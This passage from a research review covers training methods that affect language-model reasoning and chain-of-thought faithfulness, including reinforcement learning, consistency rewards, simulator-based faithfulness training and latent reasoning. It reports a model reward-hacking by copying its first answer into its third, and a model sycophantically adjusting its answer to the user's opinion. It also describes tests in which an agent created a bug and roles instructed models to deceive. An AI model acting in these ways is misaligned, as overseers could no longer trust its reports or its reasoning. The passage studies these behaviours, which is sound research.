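| Longer if-else | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While-loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Imitation raised all three models by about 40 points on the familiar kind of program. Vashishtha and colleagues report gains of 1.5 to 2 times the original accuracy from reinforcement learning on code, which roughly fits the 7B model's partial-credit scores. Reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, also improved all three models on word problems with a hidden fee, although training had included only code.

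Vashishtha and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that imitation transfers poorly. Imitation helped every model on longer programs and on programs with three hidden numbers, but it clearly failed on loops and word problems. For the smallest model, imitation worked better than reinforcement learning on the familiar programs (44.4% against 20.2%). After reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored 8.1% on loops, while the model that supplied the reasoning for imitation scored 63.1%.

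When o4-mini graded the written reasoning, the models trained by reinforcement learning got the highest marks for planning on every kind of program. They usually inferred the hidden number first and then applied it to the new input. On loops and on programs with three hidden numbers, they often followed this plan but miscalculated. The imitating models planned well on familiar programs but went back to assuming a value or splitting the problem into needless cases on harder ones.

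These grades describe the text, not its effect on the answer. There is some reason to think the text mattered. The reward depended only on the final list, so better plans probably became more common because they led to more right answers. But the same training also changes the weights that carry out silent computation, and a model that had learned to find r inside its layers might also start to write better plans.

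Requiring direct answers before and after training would help separate these explanations. If reinforcement learning raised accuracy with written steps but did not improve direct answers, the gain would depend on writing the steps. The experimenter could then edit the written value of r to check whether the answer depends on it.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports a less favourable result for reinforcement learning on formal questions about cause and effect. On interventional questions, reinforcement learning generalised better than fine-tuning for models with at least 7 billion parameters. But when training and testing both used counterfactual questions, it did worse than fine-tuning at every model size.

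This result would be more striking if the fine-tuned models answered directly, without the help of written steps. At least one of them, with 32 billion parameters, had learned to do so. If the models in the counterfactual comparison did the same, then training for direct answers beat training for written reasoning on questions that are supposed to require abduction. But a 32B model that reasoned in text, with no special training, did better than the 32B model fine-tuned to answer directly, so the study doesn't support a general claim that training can replace written reasoning.

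### Changing a premise and changing it back

Reinforcement learning on counterfactual questions normally requires known answers, which are expensive to produce. *Better Think Thrice* proposes a check that doesn't need them, called double counterfactual consistency. Suppose a model works out that 5 tickets at 4 dollars each cost 20 dollars. It then changes the price in the question to 6 dollars and gets 30. It changes the price back and answers again. The model passes if its first and third answers match, even if both are wrong.

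This tests whether a model can apply and undo a change. It doesn't test abduction, since the question states the price.

Victoria Lin and colleagues used the check in two ways to improve six open models. They had a model keep trying until its first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. They also rewarded matches in reinforcement learning. Both methods substantially raised most models' accuracy on maths word problems with an added condition or a distracting detail, and training raised it slightly more. On short programs with an altered piece of text, the Llama models improved but the others got worse. On the original maths problems, the check added little or nothing to the effect of showing the model solved examples.

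The Qwen models did worse on the problems with distracting details when given the solved examples that taught the format, but improved when given instructions alone. Lin and colleagues suspect that the examples disrupted these models' tendency to recheck their work. In one response to instructions alone, Qwen3 8B reversed the change incorrectly, then corrected the error as it continued writing. This is only one example, but it suggests that the model was using what it had written.

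Training on this reward can also have the opposite effect. The model writes all three answers in one response, so it can earn the reward by copying the first answer into the third. Lin and colleagues found signs of this shortcut in Llama 3.2 3B after training it for longer than they recommend. A model that learns the shortcut still writes a third round of reasoning, but that reasoning no longer determines the third answer. Stopping training early reduces the problem. Generating the three parts separately, and showing the model only the answer from the previous part, is more reliable but takes more computation.

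### Training the text to match the answer

A different kind of training is meant to make written reasoning show more accurately what influenced an answer. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts describe a five-step method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. The method is based on the idea that an accurate account of a model's reasoning should help a reader predict what the model would answer if the prompt were different.

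1. Make pairs of prompts. In the main version, one prompt contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, and the other is the same question without the cue.
2. Have the model answer both prompts with written reasoning.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the reasoning and answer that the first model gave with the cue. The simulator predicts the first model's answer without the cue. If it is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
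4. If it is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning, for example by admitting that the cue influenced it. The model gets up to ten attempts to write something that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. Train the model to produce the faithful reasoning more often and the unfaithful reasoning less often. Then repeat the process from step 2, for up to six rounds.

Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the training minimises

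loss = −R · log p(faithful) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(unfaithful))

Here p is the probability the model gives to a piece of reasoning together with its answer. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with showing it the answer alone.

Hase and Potts measured how often the simulator caught answers that the cue had changed and how often it correctly identified answers that the cue hadn't changed. Their score is the square root of the product of these two rates. For GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets after training. On the dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 87% of the changed answers, up from 12% before training, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

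Prompting was much less effective than training. For Qwen3-235B, training beat the best prompt by 25 points, even though one of the prompts described the test to the model. Reinforcement learning without the rewriting step took over ten hours to reach a score that the version with rewriting reached in two, and it did worse on cues that weren't included in training (67% against 81%).

In one example, a woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. GPT-OSS-120B answered "no" both before and after training, but its reasoning changed. Before training, it reasoned that the act was rude but minor. Afterwards, it first argued that the answer should be "yes", then wrote that it would adjust its response to fit the user's opinion.

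After training, the model gave the same answer but explained it more honestly. The pattern was generally the same with cues, since a simulator that saw only the answers did no better after training. So a model can learn to give a more accurate report without relying on it any more than before. Both before and after training, it may have settled on "no" before writing the first word.

The improvement was also narrow. The score rose from 34% to 72% when a cue argued for an answer, as the cues usually did, but only from 53% to 57% when it argued against one. In a second version of the method, a language model wrote the other question in each pair, for instance by changing "most" to "least". The simulator's accuracy then rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on one version didn't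 improve results on the other. The models may mainly have learned when to mention a cue.

The second version would suit the program with the hidden number r. If a model writes "r = 6", a reader can predict its answers for many other inputs, and training could reward reasoning that makes those predictions accurate. The most useful cases would be those where the model gets r wrong, because when it gets r right, the simulator may be able to solve the program itself without reading the reasoning.

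### Training without written steps

Some researchers train models to keep the benefit of written steps without writing them. In implicit chain-of-thought, as Gurnee and colleagues describe it, training on reasoning text shapes a model's computation even though the model leaves that text out when it is in use. Another approach replaces the text with vectors. Jia Liang and Liangming Pan studied a method of this kind, called CODI, in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*

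CODI trains one network to do a task in two ways. In "teacher" mode, the network writes every intermediate result and then the answer. In "student" mode, it produces a fixed number of vectors in place of the written steps and then gives the answer. Each vector is fed back in as the network's next input. Training also pushes the student's activations just before the answer closer to the teacher's. Unlike a row of dots, these vectors can carry an intermediate result back to the bottom layer.

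Liang and Pan used small networks, usually with three layers and six of these latent vectors. The task was to start with the first number, then repeatedly multiply by the next number, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which leaves a remainder of 42, so the answer is 42.

With two updates like these, the network did compute step by step. Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result from the latent vectors. They also replaced the activations at the marker just before the first latent vector with those from another run, which had the same last input but a different intermediate result. The network then gave the other run's answer 90% of the time. The same swap at the last latent vector had no effect, so the network evidently used the intermediate result early. The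 last input reached the answer by a separate, more direct route.

Both intermediate results usually appeared when there were three updates, but only the last one or two appeared when there were four or more, even with 31.

This often worked because some updates erase information about earlier results. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so many different earlier results give the same remainder. With a prime number such as 41 in place of 50, no update loses information, and the answer depends on every input. In that case, the intermediate results disappeared from the latent vectors and accuracy collapsed. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained to write steps, to use latent vectors, or to do neither, averaged over sequences of up to 32 inputs.

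| Divisor | Written steps | Latent vectors | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 43 (prime) | 28.7 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| 46 | 93.6 | 16.7 | 5.9 |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| 48 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 25.8 |

For all ten divisors that Liang and Pan tried, latent vectors did better than no steps and worse than written ones. The number 46 (2 × 23) behaves almost like a prime, because most of the information in a result survives unless the network has to multiply by exactly 23. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task with no arithmetic, where each update looked up the next state in a fixed table.

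Predicting the outcome of a causal chain has a similar structure. If some link gives the same result for the actual and the altered value, the change stops there, and a network that follows only the last few links will often be right. If every link passes the change on, the network has to follow the whole chain. This study suggests that CODI's training would work better on the first kind of chain. However, three layers are too few for the pairwise method to cover 31 updates, so a deeper network might do better. But with 50 as the divisor, networks with up to seven layers, or with up to 20 latent vectors, still mostly tracked the last results.

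The written steps still mattered during training. When Liang and Pan dropped the teacher's task and stopped matching the student's activations to the teacher's, the late intermediate results were no longer reliably readable. The student never wrote these results, but it seems to have learned to compute them because the same network was also trained to write them.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

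In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also used text in training to change what Claude Haiku 4.5 does when it doesn't write that text. They call the method counterfactual reflection training. They stopped the model partway through each of 10,000 tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

To produce good replies, the researchers showed the model principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection applying them to the task. They then trained the model to write the reflection without seeing the principles. The training didn't reward or demonstrate any particular way of continuing the task.

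Gurnee and colleagues tested the model without interrupting it or asking it to reflect. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and created one itself. The model had to write a progress report. The other test gave the model 100 professional roles, each with a hidden instruction to deceive, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. A language model graded the replies from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive).

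The Jacobian lens showed that, after training, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" were more active while the model was still reading the prompt. To test whether these concepts affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the activations of both the original and trained models.

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, concepts removed | Trained, concepts removed |
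|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on the invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Roles with a hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the concepts undid almost all of the improvement and left the original model unchanged. The second result is weaker because both models became more deceptive, and the difference between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement on that test must have come from other changes or from concepts that the researchers didn't remove.

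Gurnee and colleagues had predicted this effect. They think a model reasons silently with the same activations it would use to put a concept into words, so training it to say something in a given situation should also change how it thinks there. The first test supports this view well. However, reading and writing so much about honesty may instead have made the model more honest everywhere, whether or not the reflections were tied to particular moments in a task. Training on the same reflections attached to unrelated tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

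The experiment was about a general concern for honesty, which is quite different from an exact intermediate value, but the same method could be tried on full counterfactual questions. An experimenter could stop a model just after it has read the program with the hidden number, ask "What must r have been?", and train it only on the replies. The experimenter would then test the model on programs it hadn't seen, asking for the new output as a direct answer. If accuracy rose, and fell again when the experimenter removed the concept of the correct r from the activations, the model would have needed text about r to learn the task but not to answer the question.
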